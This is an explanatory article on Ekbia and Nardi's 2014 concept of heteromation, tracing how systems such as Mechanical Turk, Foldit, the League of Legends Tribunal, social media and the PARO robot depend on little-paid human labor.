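# Heteromation: Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's 2014 Paper on the Hidden Division of Labor Between Humans and Machines

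## What is the paper, and what ideas did it build on?

*Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014) is a paper by Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi on how computer systems divide work between people and machines. Ekbia and Nardi argue that designers used to try to keep people out of such systems, but that many newer systems depend on people for critical tasks. They called this arrangement heteromation. These people are mostly the system's own users, and they usually get little or no pay, even though the system cannot run, or cannot make money, without them.

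In 2014 Ekbia was an informatics scholar at Indiana University in Bloomington (informatics here means the study of computing together with the people and organizations that use it). He was also a critic of artificial intelligence and had published a book on it, *Artificial Dreams*, in 2008. One of his complaints was about autonomy, and Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović (2015) restated it in *On the Margins of the Machine*, which applies the idea of heteromation to robots. AI researchers commonly define an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it in pursuit of its own goals. Ekbia and his co-authors object that this definition reduces the environment to a set of features for the agent to sense and act upon. In practice, the agent would fail without what the people in that environment do. Ekbia called the outlook that leaves out this dependence "Autonomist AI", and he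 thought it had survived several changes of technique in the field.

Nardi was an anthropologist in the informatics department of the University of California, Irvine. Since about 1990 she had studied how people use computers, from building spreadsheets to playing the online game World of Warcraft. She had also studied who owns the modifications that players write for commercial games, a question closely related to what users should get for their work.

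Ekbia and Nardi published the paper in June 2014 in First Monday, a peer-reviewed journal about the internet that has been free to read online since 1996. Nardi had written there in 2000 about the unrecorded effort that office workers put into maintaining their personal networks. The 2014 paper combines a short history with an analysis of several cases. Ekbia and Nardi expanded its argument into a book in 2017.

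### Automation and augmentation

Automation is the use of machines to do a task with as little human intervention as possible. In their abstract, Ekbia and Nardi say more strongly that its aim was "to disallow human intervention at nearly all points in the system". The purest example is the "lights-out" factory, which Ekbia and colleagues present as an ideal of early robotics in the 1960s and 1970s. Robots work there around the clock with the lights off, since no people are present. Telecommunications engineers had a similar idea, the "dark" network operations center, where machines would run the network by themselves.

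According to Ekbia and colleagues, neither ideal was ever achieved in practice. But they grant in the same paper that automation has profoundly changed manufacturing, data processing and financial services, and that a factory full of robots may keep only a few technicians. On their account, automation failed at the last step, going from a few people to none.

In their 2014 paper, Ekbia and Nardi write that automation drove out a "large population" and that newer systems draw these people back in. The first claim implies that automation mostly worked, and the second implies that machines still fall short somewhere. Both can be true if they apply to different tasks, but it is less clear that the people drawn back in are the same ones who were driven out. A welder who lost a job to a robot may not be the person who now labels images online for a few cents each.

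Augmentation instead aims to have the machine extend what a person can do while the person directs the work. The classic program for it is *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report that the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote at the Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force's research office (Engelbart, 1962). Engelbart asked readers to picture an architect at a desk with a screen about three feet on a side. A computer controls the screen and does the drawing and calculation, while the architect decides what the building should be.

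In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a version that appeared a year later, Engelbart (1963) defined the goal as making a person better able to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purpose, and solve it. He focused throughout on one person with a problem, and wrote of using technology to give "direct aid to an individual". The research plan in his report started with computer programmers.

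People judge an automated system by how little it leaves for them to do, and an augmenting system by how much more they can do with it. Neither standard quite fits the case where a person works so that a computer system can do its job.

### Invisible work

Research on invisible work was well under way by 2014, and Nardi had contributed to it. Invisible work is work that a system or organization needs but that nobody sees, counts or credits as work. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss (1999) argued that no work is inherently visible or invisible. They argued that people always see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs. Which indicators count depends on the setting and on negotiation among the people involved.

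Star and Strauss wrote for a special issue of the journal Computer Supported Cooperative Work. Nardi and Engeström (1999) edited the issue and introduced it under the title *A Web on the Wind* (Yrjö Engeström is a Finnish researcher on work and learning). Their introduction picks out several ways in which, according to Star and Strauss, work drops out of view:

- An employer treats a domestic worker as a non-person, so that the house is clean and nobody cleaned it.
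- A nurse's activities fade into the background of the ward, although the nurse stands in plain sight.
- Managers look at people and their work only through formal or numerical indicators, and whatever the indicators omit disappears.

The case of the indicators comes closest to heteromation. Ekbia and colleagues describe heteromated systems as reducing people to "a set of skills, attributes, and/or preferences", which doesn't include their effort. An algorithm can then sort and manage this set.

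One study in the special issue shows how such an omission can make a system worse. Michael Muller examined directory assistance at the telephone company US West, as Nardi and Engeström report. Managers thought the operators' job was routine. They had in mind a standard request, the "canonical call", and the company's partly automated system followed that pattern. But callers often made muddled requests, and the operators had to work out what they wanted. Muller and his colleagues used this knowledge in a redesign, changing how the conversation was divided between machine and operator and how much time each part took. The new version did better than the first prototype, which was designed without this knowledge, on customer acceptance, operator acceptance and time spent per inquiry. This is only one system in one company, but the measured results are evidence that overlooking hidden work can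 harm a system's performance as well as workers' feelings.

Star used the word "deletion" for leaving work out of an account. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who also contributed to the issue, found that AI researchers deleted some of their own work. They described their work as programming and system design, and left out the meetings and conversations they needed to build anything. Ekbia and colleagues apply Star's word to robotics in general. An audience watching a robot act "autonomously" in a demonstration does not see the faculty, researchers and students who made it.

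Ekbia and Nardi applied the idea to a somewhat different situation. In the 1999 issue, the invisible workers are mostly employees, and the danger is that a manager who cannot see their work will abolish it. Apple, for example, closed its corporate library during a round of budget cuts. Staff had shown an executive around the library in September 1997, hoping to save it, but the executive remarked that the engineers should already know all this. In the 2014 paper, the invisible workers are largely users, whom the company does not employ. The company's owners have no reason to abolish work that their system depends on, but invisibility still harms these workers because nobody asks what their work should pay.

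In the older research, Nardi and Engeström also caution that visibility and invisibility are neither good nor bad in themselves. Employees sometimes need to keep parts of their day out of sight, and Star and Strauss pointed out that devices such as smart badges might let employers monitor even highly creative work. Calling work invisible therefore isn't enough to show that someone has wronged the person who does it, because that also requires a claim about who gains.

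### Surplus value

The paper draws on Karl Marx's theory of surplus value, which is the value that workers create beyond what they are paid and that the owner of the business keeps. Suppose a worker adds $20 of value an hour, after the cost of materials and machines, and works eight hours for a daily wage of $100. Five hours of work cover the wage, and the other three produce $60 for the owner. Marx measured the rate of surplus value by dividing the surplus by the wage, which gives 60 percent here. If the wage for the same day falls to $10, the surplus rises to $150 and the rate to 1,500 percent. With no wage, the whole $160 is surplus and the rate has no finite value.

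This theory appealed to Ekbia and Nardi because they were interested in systems that run on very cheap or free labor. They adopted only part of it, the idea that under capitalism a company's owners can extract economic value from people's labor at the laborers' expense. In 2015 Ekbia and colleagues described their concept of labor as only "roughly" Marx's and granted that the word has other meanings. Besides the product of the labor, Ekbia and Nardi counted as the owners' gain what a company saves when algorithms and fellow users manage, schedule, train and discipline its workers.

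Marx's idea of surplus value fits loosely here in at least two ways. His worker sells hours to an employer for a wage and needs the wage to live, whereas a person who plays a game or posts a photograph has usually sold nothing and may be enjoying it. Nobody has a figure like the $20 an hour for such a person either, because the company's income also depends on its engineers, servers and advertisers, and no obvious rule separates out the users' share. Ekbia and Nardi can use surplus value to ask who ends up with the value that users help to create, but they would need much more to calculate how much users are owed.

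Surplus value and invisible work are separate ideas, but heteromation involves both. A salaried employee whose tact holds a team together does invisible work and may have no grievance about pay, while a factory worker's labor is visible and still yields a surplus. Ekbia and colleagues say that labor "disappears into a reward system", with video games and social media as their examples. The likes, the followers or the fun of the puzzle hide the fact that anyone is working, and people who do not think of themselves as working are unlikely to ask for wages. A sceptic could reply that they do not ask because the fun is reward enough, and the concept of surplus value gives no way to decide between these explanations.

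### Inverse instrumentality

Two years before the heteromation paper, Ekbia and Nardi worked out part of its argument in a chapter called "Inverse Instrumentality: How Technologies Objectify Patients and Players". It appeared in *Materiality and Organizing*, an Oxford University Press collection that Nardi edited with the organization scholars Paul Leonardi and Jannis Kallinikos. The three editors also wrote the opening chapter, *The challenge of materiality* (Kallinikos, Leonardi and Nardi, 2012).

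People ordinarily use an instrument for their own purposes, as Engelbart's architect uses the computer. Ekbia and Nardi held that in some large systems the relation also runs the other way, because the people who design and operate the system strategically insert human beings at points where it could not otherwise function. The user becomes a means of making the system work, which is what "objectify" refers to in the title.

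Their cases were patients and game players. A patient who types daily blood pressure readings into an online health record, for example, does so for his or her own health and may well benefit. But the record is also a database, which would be empty without those readings. Similarly, a multiplayer game can't be played unless other players turn up. A person can supply part of a system by using it, so the chapter's title shouldn't be read as saying that patients and players get nothing out of it.

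The 2014 paper kept this central relation. It calls end users "indispensable mediators", meaning that a system needs them in order to work, as the patients and players were needed. Games also remained among the cases, now represented by Foldit and League of Legends. The abstract does not include patients among the cases, but Ekbia and colleagues cite the 2014 paper for a list of heteromated systems that includes personal health records.

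Ekbia and Nardi added the economics and the history, in which people return to computing after automation has pushed them out. The 2012 title points to the wrong of treating people as objects, while the 2014 abstract places the problem in "reward, fulfilment, and compensation", and the subtitle refers to a division of labor. This is harder to prove than the claim that a user is a working part of a system, which only requires showing that the system stops or degrades when the user leaves. To show that the user is also an underpaid laborer, Ekbia and Nardi have to establish that the activity has economic value, that someone else keeps most of that value, and that whatever the user gets in return is not a fair exchange.

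## How does heteromation differ from automation and augmentation?

In the abstract of their 2014 paper, Ekbia and Nardi define technologies of heteromation as those that "push critical tasks to end users as indispensable mediators". A task is critical if the system can't work without it. End users are the people who use a finished system, such as players, patients or shoppers. The verb "push" implies that designers or owners chose to give users this work.

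*Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2024) treats self-checkout as a specific case of heteromation. The machine reads barcodes and adds up the bill, but the customer has to find each barcode, hold it to the scanner and bag the item. Customers do this work for free, though cashiers used to be paid for it.

### Who works, who directs and who gains

The three arrangements differ in who does the critical task, who directs the work, who gets the credit and who gains.

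| | Automation | Augmentation | Heteromation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the critical task? | The machine | A person, with the machine's help | End users or cheap workers, with the machine doing the rest |
| Who directs the work? | Designers and owners, in advance | The person doing it | Mostly the system's owner, through its rules and software |
| Who gets the credit? | The machine | The person | The machine, or nobody if the work looks like play |
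| Who gains? | Mainly the owner, who saves on wages | Mainly the person, or their employer | Mainly the owner, while users get some enjoyment, convenience or a little money |

Under augmentation, the answer to all four questions is roughly the person at the screen, at least for Engelbart's architect. Heteromation separates the person who does the work from the one who directs it. Irani (2021), in *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, a review of Ekbia and Nardi's later book, quotes their phrase "invisible control" to describe this separation. People actively take part, but someone else has decided what they can do. For example, a customer at a self-checkout does the scanning but may need an employee's permission to remove an item scanned by mistake.

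People can disagree about how much of the work a machine does. Amazon's "Just Walk Out" system uses cameras and sensors to detect what shoppers take and charges them as they leave. Moradi and colleagues cite a 2024 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that about 1,000 people in India had manually reviewed roughly 70 percent of the system's transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that people were watching shoppers from afar and said these workers did ordinary labeling and annotation for AI. On either account, people whom shoppers never saw were helping the system work. But a strict reading of the 2014 definition excludes them because they weren't end users.

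The owner doesn't always gain much, either. Target, Walmart and Dollar General have all cut back on self-checkout, often citing losses and theft. Stores that keep the machines still need staff to watch them. Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers, who described dealing with several customers at once, solving problems and policing theft. Work in the ordinary checkout lanes also became harder, because customers with easy purchases had gone to the machines.

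### Drawing people back in

Ekbia and Nardi write that the people driven out by automation return because "one technology fills the gap created by the other". This could mean that when a company replaces its staff with machines, the machines can't do everything the staff did, so somebody has to do the rest. Users are an obvious choice because they cost the company very little.

This order fits self-checkout fairly well, but companies have also shifted work to customers without first trying and failing to automate it. In 1916 Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly, a grocery store where customers picked goods from the shelves themselves. Moradi and colleagues explain that shoppers had typically handed a list to a clerk, who measured and packed everything. Saunders saved clerks' labor by changing the store's layout.

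Sometimes the human work comes before the automation. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (Ekbia, Mattioli, Kouper and colleagues, 2015) describes Moon Zoo, a project in which thousands of volunteers labeled craters in pictures of the Moon. Developers then used the labeled pictures to create and test software that would find craters automatically. By labeling the craters well, the volunteers would make some of their own work unnecessary. Similarly, *From Form to Content* (Ekbia and Nardi, 2018) counts Uber's drivers as heteromated while noting that the company planned to replace them with automated vehicles. So the sequence in the abstract is one route to heteromation, but the definition doesn't require it.

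### The four-step pattern

In 2015, with Selma Šabanović, a researcher on human-robot interaction, Ekbia and colleagues restated this history as a pattern that a single technology can go through. They called it a rough pattern and cited the 2014 paper for its appearance in other areas of computing. It has four steps:

1. Someone introduces an innovation that promises to automate an activity and reduce people's burden.
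2. Technical limitations keep the innovation from fulfilling that promise.
3. People come in as users, customers, participants or cheap laborers and compensate for the shortfall.
4. Their contribution goes unacknowledged and unrewarded.

The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, goes through the first three steps easily. Its makers sell it as autonomous, but studies in people's homes found that households do significant work to prepare for it. They clear the floor, move furniture, put up barriers where it might get stuck, and help it when it can't find its way.

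The fourth step is less certain, because the household does get a clean floor. Its members go unrewarded only if looking after the robot takes about as much effort as vacuuming. The first step doesn't fit social media, one of Ekbia and Nardi's main examples of heteromation, because no social network was launched with a promise to automate people's posts. The pattern seems to suit robots better than it suits some of the systems for which Ekbia and Nardi invented the word.

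### A robot seal in a nursing home

Ekbia and colleagues apply the idea most fully to PARO, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal. They added this case in a 2015 extension of the argument, and it isn't in the 2014 abstract. Sensors and microphones under PARO's white plush fur let it respond to touch, sound and hugging. It is intended for patients with dementia, and several studies found that it improved their moods, reduced their stress and increased their interactions with others.

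PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, wrote that the robot "acts autonomously" while receiving stimulation from its environment. Ekbia and colleagues also cite him on the aim of using social robots to save costs. Together, these statements suggest a companion that would need little staff time.

A three-month study in a US nursing home, reported in Chang, Šabanović and Huber's *Social Shaping of Interactions between Older Adults and the Seal-Like Robot PARO* (2013), provides evidence of the shortfall. The researchers left the robot on a table in the lobby or the activity area for an hour, two or three times a week, where anyone could approach it. On average, 47 people were present during a session, including about 26 staff and only nine residents. About nine people per session looked at PARO and about three petted it, but hardly anyone held it. Residents, staff and visitors all ignored it more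 often than not.

Part of the trouble was that many residents had poor sight or hearing and the rooms were noisy. One woman walked past the robot for weeks before she noticed it, and then she was excited to interact with it. PARO's behavior also put people off. One resident talked to it at length at their first meeting, but at the second couldn't work out what it was looking at and ended up asking, "Are you mad at me?"

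Staff and family then made up for what the robot lacked. Staff showed residents how to pet PARO and talked to them about it. One resident with late-stage dementia and severe hearing loss took no interest until a staff member did this. Her family encouraged her in a later session, and she started talking to the robot and discussing it with others at the table, who joined in. Chang, Sabanovic and Huber (2014), in *Observational study of naturalistic interactions with the socially assistive robot PARO*, concluded that mediation by staff and family was "integral to successful interactions" between residents and the robot. A Danish study, *The Woman with the Dog* by Felding and colleagues (2024), similarly found that pet robots need "care and tinkering" before they become part of a nursing home.

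PARO did better in a group activity that the same American team observed for eight weeks at a retirement facility. *Situated Analysis of Interactions between Cognitively Impaired Older Adults* (2013) reports that participants became more active physically and verbally. A therapist asked questions, demonstrated the robot and drew people's attention to one another, adapting these methods to each person. The setting was too different from the lobby for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that PARO can work well alongside a skilled person.

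The second and third steps therefore have reasonable support, though much of it comes from one research team, and one of its members, Šabanović, also worked on the 2015 paper. There were exceptions, such as the resident who worried that PARO was angry, who had first approached it on her own. It's also unclear how much the need for prompting proves. A deck of cards does nothing for a patient until somebody deals, and that isn't considered a failure of the cards. PARO differs from the cards because its inventor described it as autonomous.

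The fourth step has the weakest support. Ekbia and colleagues write that the owners of nursing homes "extract profit from patients' labor", but they give no figures for profits or for the time that staff spend on the robot. The staff already earn wages, and according to Irani, the later book also describes caregivers using PARO as a respite from the work of interacting with residents, which is a kind of benefit. PARO's developers also gave the human contribution some acknowledgment, even if it brings no extra pay. Shibata had helped to develop training and certification for caregivers, and Kazuyoshi Wada, a long-term collaborator, was writing guidelines based on how therapists used the robot.

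### Mixed autonomy

Roboticists already used the term "mixed autonomy" for machines that handle some tasks alone and request human help with other, known tasks, such as identifying an image. For example, a remote operator might tell a robot where to go while the robot avoids obstacles on its own.

Ekbia and colleagues call the difference between this and heteromation subtle but critical. In heteromation, they write, the system "is not ever actually autonomous, but always requires human mediation". In their examples, a Roomba left to itself won't clean the house, and PARO won't improve anyone's health without people to make it work.

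But whether a system is ever autonomous depends on how one describes its task. A Roomba can vacuum a clear floor by itself but needs someone to clear the next one, which sounds a lot like mixed autonomy. The word "known" may better distinguish mixed autonomy from heteromation. If engineers know which tasks a robot will hand over, they can plan for the help, and someone can budget for it. Moving chairs for a Roomba or coaxing a resident toward PARO is easy to leave out of the plan.

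Heteromation and mixed autonomy can still overlap. Ekbia and colleagues count microwork platforms as heteromated, and they use labeling an image, a typical piece of microwork, as an example of a known task in mixed autonomy. A robot that sent images it couldn't identify to microworkers would therefore fit both terms. Mixed autonomy describes how the robot and the microworkers share the tasks, while heteromation also concerns what the workers get in return.

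### When the two conditions come apart

Heteromation combines a technical condition, that the system fails without people, with an economic one, that these people go largely unrewarded. Ekbia and Nardi don't always require both. The definition in the 2014 abstract contains only the technical condition, and the abstract mentions pay only afterwards, as something the new systems unsettle. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* also uses the word for technologies that need active human involvement on a large scale, whether or not that involvement is paid. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025), a summary of work by David Nemer and a co-author, "heteromated" likewise means "dependent on human labor".

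The 2015 robotics paper leaves unclear whether heteromated labor must be poorly rewarded. Its fourth step says that people go unrewarded, but the paper later says society might "compensate heteromated labor by raising wages", which suggests that labor can be well paid and still count as heteromated. By 2018 Ekbia and Nardi had made low reward part of the definition, writing of people "providing labor in unrewarded or minimally rewarded ways". They added that poorly paid jobs in fast food, nursing homes and similar places "are not heteromated", so low pay isn't enough by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the PARO example, unless heteromation applies to single tasks. A nursing aide's job as a whole might then not be heteromated, while the ten minutes spent coaxing a resident toward the robot would be.

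Two test cases, neither taken from Ekbia and Nardi, show how much the classification depends on the wording of the definition. The first is a well-paid airline pilot who supervises an autopilot. The autopilot can hold a course and an altitude, but the airline relies on the pilot to talk to air traffic control, judge the weather and take over in an emergency. If the pilot counts as an end user of the autopilot, the 2014 definition seems to make this heteromation. The 2015 suggestion about wages implies that a good salary wouldn't change that. The fourth step and the 2018 definition both exclude the pilot, because the passengers know about the pilot and the airline pays for the work. Mixed autonomy probably describes the cockpit better, since pilots train for a known set of tasks.

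The second is an unpaid Wikipedia editor. Wikipedia would have no articles without its editors, so the technical condition holds. But a nonprofit foundation runs the site, and it has no shareholders to keep the surplus. If heteromation requires corporate owners to profit from the labor, as the 2015 paper's use of Marx suggests, the editor falls outside it. Nardi and Ekbia (2017), in *Automation and Heteromation*, use broader wording. They include volunteer work such as citizen science and refer to economic value for "companies and organizations", which would cover Wikipedia. Whether the editor's work counts therefore depends on who gains from it as well as on the missing wage. A search company may profit from showing Wikipedia's text, but it didn't ask the editor to write it.

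Both possible definitions of heteromation have drawbacks. If needing human help is enough to make a system heteromated, the term covers almost any machine with an operator, including a car. If the people helping must also receive little reward, heteromation is a bargain between people more than a type of technology. A nursing home could then end heteromation by giving its staff a raise, even if PARO still needed just as much of their help. The second definition seems closer to what worries Ekbia and Nardi, but it means that nobody can identify a heteromated system just by studying how it works.

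The line between heteromation and augmentation isn't clear either. The therapist in the group sessions chose the methods and used PARO to get more out of the participants, which is close to what Engelbart meant by augmentation. The therapist also supplied what the robot lacked, so both descriptions can apply to the same hour of work. Irani reports that, in Ekbia and Nardi's later view, technology is never simply a "tool" that extends human agency. If so, there may be no pure cases of augmentation, and it differs from heteromation in degree.

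The most workable test may be who directs the work, especially whether the person doing it can choose its purpose or stop. A therapist who finds that PARO isn't helping can put it away and try something else, but an aide whose manager has scheduled an hour with the robot has to keep coaxing.

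## What do the paper's examples show?

The abstract of Ekbia and Nardi's 2014 paper lists four cases but doesn't describe them: Amazon Mechanical Turk, the video games Foldit and League of Legends, and social media. The evidence on how they work and what people get from them therefore comes from other studies, some by Ekbia and Nardi. Mechanical Turk is the only case where people take part mainly for money, and it has the best data.

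### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk was a website for microwork, where people did small online tasks for small payments. Amazon developed it because many products in its store had duplicate pages, and its engineers had decided that artificial intelligence couldn't find them. People checked the pages from their own computers instead, and Amazon paid them per product. Amazon opened the site to other companies in 2005. The name comes from an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside.

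Irani, then a doctoral student in Nardi's department, described how the site worked in an essay for the magazine Limn. A customer, called a requester, posted tasks with a price for each. A worker accepted a task and submitted an answer. The requester then approved the answer and paid, or rejected it and paid nothing. Requesters often gave the same task to several workers and treated the most common answer as correct, so a careful worker who disagreed with the majority could go unpaid. Requesters kept the rights to the work even if they refused to pay for it.

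Workers could complain to a requester about a rejection, but they seldom got a personal reply, and Amazon didn't require one. One large requester told Irani that reading a worker's email "costs more than what you paid them". Amazon's terms also made the workers independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage. Irani points out that US law treats contractors this way on the assumption that they run their own businesses and can profit from their judgment and risk-taking. Workers who tag photographs for a few cents each have few chances to do that.

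### What the workers earned

In 2017 Nardi and Ekbia put the workers' pay at about $2.00 an hour. Later that year Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) found nearly the same figure in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. Earlier research had mostly relied on workers' own estimates, but Hara and colleagues used data from a browser add-on that workers had installed to see their hourly rates. The add-on recorded what each task paid, when the worker accepted it, and when they submitted or abandoned it. Between September 2014 and January 2017 it logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers.

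It is hard to work out an hourly wage from such a log. Suppose a worker accepts two ten-cent tasks at 9:00 and finishes one at 9:02 and the other at 9:04. Adding up the time each task was open gives six minutes and a wage of $2.00 an hour, but the worker spent only four minutes on them, which gives $3.00. Leaving out the gaps between tasks makes the wage too high, because workers also spend unpaid time searching for the next task. Hara and colleagues therefore calculated the wage in three ways. The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour depending on the method, and only about 4 percent averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

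Unpaid time was part of the reason. Workers gave up about 13 percent of tasks without submitting them, and these tasks took up nearly a third of the recorded hours. The log doesn't record why they gave up, though unclear instructions and broken pages are likely causes. Some of those hours probably weren't work. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds, but the average was more than six minutes. A few very long tasks therefore make up much of the total, and workers may have left these open after walking away.

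Workers lost much less time to rejections. The add-on recorded the outcome of about 30 percent of all tasks, and requesters rejected only 0.6 percent of those. But a low approval rate could shut a worker out of future tasks, so some workers may have abandoned tasks they thought requesters might reject.

The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, well above the minimum wage. The low wages came largely from a smaller group of requesters who posted huge numbers of low-paying tasks. Data transcription, with more than 300,000 tasks in the log, paid a median of $1.24 an hour, while evaluating videos paid $10.30.

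The median of $2 an hour may not describe people who did this work full time, because workers chose whether to install the add-on and half of them logged about six hours of work or less. Hara and colleagues also didn't know where the workers lived. Many were in India, where $2 buys more than it does in the United States, so the US minimum wage is the wrong comparison for them. Still, the wage study remains the best evidence on pay, and it supports Nardi and Ekbia's figure. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (2022) relied on the same study five years later.

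### Turkopticon and the question of choice

Requesters could see a worker's approval rate, but Amazon gave workers no comparable rating of requesters. Ellmer, in *The Digital Division of Labor*, argues that the site's design gave requesters more power and information than it gave workers. Irani and M. Six Silberman, a fellow designer and activist, tried to correct some of this imbalance. In 2008 they posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked workers to draft a bill of rights. Workers commonly complained about low or late pay, arbitrary rejections and requesters who didn't answer messages.

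The next year they launched Turkopticon, a website and browser add-on that showed workers' reviews of requesters alongside the tasks. By 2016, it had more than 55,000 registered users and 287,000 reviews (Irani and Silberman, *Stories We Tell About Labor*, 2016). Workers later ran it themselves. Krista Pawloski, who became one of its lead organizers in 2020, writes in the article *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, which the magazine In These Times ran in 2026, that Turkopticon helped more than 1,000 workers overturn mistaken suspensions.

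Turkopticon is also a useful test of the idea of heteromation. Like Yelp, it would have been useless without its reviewers, who worked for free. Nardi and Ekbia count writing for Yelp as heteromated labor, but it would be odd to say the same of writing for Turkopticon, because the benefit went to other workers.

Irani and Silberman also object that press coverage of Turkopticon treated its designers as the people with ideas and the workers as cogs, even though workers had organized forums and shared advice. Ekbia and Nardi run some of the same risk when they describe people as "driven out" and "drawn back", because those phrases leave little room for what the workers did on their own behalf.

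Defenders of the site replied that workers chose to accept low pay. Krystal Kauffman, who started there in 2015 after an illness forced her to work from home, disagrees. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), she writes that she "had no meaningful choice". Her situation wasn't rare, but it may not have been typical. According to *Frustration and ennui*, a quarter of the workers in a Pew Research canvass got all or most of their income from the site.

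Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, about a month after announcing the closure. Kauffman objects to both the closure and the pay. These objections are consistent because a bad deal can still be the best one someone has. Workers took the deal because they preferred it to their alternatives, which doesn't show that the pay was fair.

Mechanical Turk fits the economic side of heteromation best of the four cases. It also fits the history given in the paper's abstract, since Amazon brought people in where its software had failed. Amazon's page for the site, which carried the closing notice, still listed finding duplicate data among the things people do "much more effectively than computers". The term "end users" fits the workers less well, because the finished product went to the requesters and their customers.

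The case also helps explain how workers can be both indispensable and badly paid. Requesters needed a crowd, but no particular person in it. As Irani observes, the system kept running whether or not an individual worker complained, refused a low price or left. Workers could have gained bargaining power only by acting together, which was hard because the site kept them anonymous to one another.

### Foldit

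Foldit is an online puzzle game about proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Players reshape a model of a protein and score points for better folds.

The biochemist David Baker explained the game's origin in an interview, *Protein designer David Baker* (2020). His laboratory used computers to predict how proteins fold. When it ran out of room for the machines, it asked volunteers to lend time on their home computers, which showed the folding as a screen saver. Some volunteers who watched it wrote that the computer wasn't doing a very good job and that they could do better. Baker and a computer scientist then developed the idea of turning the folding into a game.

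This origin fits awkwardly with heteromation, which is supposed to "push" tasks to users, because the volunteers asked for the task themselves. They did, however, fill a gap the software had left.

*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) provides some good evidence of the players' skill. It describes a contest in which trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and automatic programs modeled the same protein. Crystallographers use X-rays to map where the electrons in a protein are, and then fit a model of the protein into the map. The work is slow and difficult, and about 85 percent of published crystal structures contain detectable errors. A team of Foldit players produced the most accurate structure, once the organizers had excluded the parts of the protein without a fixed shape. This is an impressive result against both experts and software,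 though it concerns only one protein.

Foldit's players have received credit but no wages. The game's 2010 paper in Nature lists "Foldit players" among its authors, and *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) comes with a full list of players and an account of their strategies. The last step of the pattern Ekbia and colleagues describe, in which people's contribution goes "unacknowledged and unrewarded", is therefore at best half true of Foldit. The gains are also spread more widely than on Mechanical Turk, since scientists get publications and other researchers can use the results. Like Wikipedia, Foldit has no shareholders to keep a surplus.

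AI programs such as AlphaFold have since become very good at predicting protein structures, Foldit's original purpose, but people still contribute at a different point in the research. By 2020, according to Baker, the game had already moved from prediction to designing new proteins. The 2025 paper reports that players now also correct structures that scientists determined by experiment, in a series called Reconstruction puzzles.

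### The League of Legends Tribunal

The Tribunal dealt with players who misbehaved in League of Legends, an online team game owned by Riot Games. Players reported offenders and judged the reported cases, and an algorithm then processed these judgments and decided on the punishment. Ekbia and colleagues describe the Tribunal briefly in their 2015 paper, citing a study by Yubo Kou and Nardi, and call it a "heteromated system of discipline".

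The division of work made sense, at least for Riot. Judging whether a remark was harassment or a joke requires some understanding of people and of the game, which players already had. Software can cheaply turn many such judgments into a penalty. Without the players, Riot would have had to hire moderators or tolerate more abuse. Ekbia and colleagues give other examples of unpaid work in video games, such as writing documentation, training newcomers and making modifications that extend a game.

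The Tribunal fits the term "end users" better than Mechanical Turk does, because the judges were the game's own players. It is less clear that their task was critical. Matches could have run without the Tribunal, though they might have been so unpleasant that people quit. The case illustrates how heteromation can work, but Ekbia and Nardi don't say how much time the judges spent or how much money the company saved, so readers can't tell how much value it extracted.

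Like players in the Tribunal, jurors judge other people's conduct for little money, and in many cases somebody else decides the sentence. Few people call this exploitation, because the court serves the public. A game company has its own income to protect, but players also benefit when abusive people leave. To show that the exchange was unfair, Ekbia and Nardi would need to compare these two benefits, which takes more than a short description of the Tribunal.

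### Social media

A social network provides the software for storing and sorting posts, most of which come from its users. No company could pay staff to write personal news for each user's friends. Users write it unpaid and get contact, attention and entertainment in return.

Social media companies make money from their users' activity. Users' posts attract other people, whose attention the companies can sell to advertisers. Users also reveal their jobs, interests and acquaintances, which helps advertisers choose who sees an advertisement. Ekbia and colleagues say that users of Twitter and LinkedIn, for example, fill the companies' databases with personal information, which the companies can resell or use to drive advertising.

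Nardi and Ekbia went further in 2017, calling such contributions "the sole basis of the business model" for Twitter, Yelp and Tripadvisor. This seems too strong, since users don't produce the income alone, but the companies would have nothing to sell without them.

A telephone company also has no business unless people call each other, but hardly anyone thinks that callers work for it. The telephone company charges for the call, while the social network makes money from what people say and reveal. So the argument that users are laborers depends more on the sale of their attention and data than on the fact that the network needs them.

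It is also hard to say which activities count as labor. Writing a careful review or keeping up a professional profile takes effort, but the summary of Ekbia and Nardi's later book, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, also includes "clicks and swipes" among the activities that yield value to others. If a click is labor because an advertiser will pay for it, then watching a television commercial is labor too. The concept is therefore harder to apply to social media than to the other cases, although social media involves far more people.

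### Does enjoyment count as pay?

To explain why heteromation works, Ekbia and colleagues list several motives besides money. Social media users get "micro-validation", such as likes and followers. Players get mental stimulation, and people who wear fitness trackers may get healthier. Others want to help, or feel that their job or social custom requires them to take part. Most people probably have more than one of these motives. Nardi co-wrote a study of microworkers titled *Not Just in it for the Money*, though Hara and colleagues stress that income is microworkers' main goal.

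These motives support the objection that the fun is reward enough. Foldit and League of Legends players choose to play, enjoy it and can stop whenever they like. Many people pay to play games, so it is strange to call playing a free one unpaid work.

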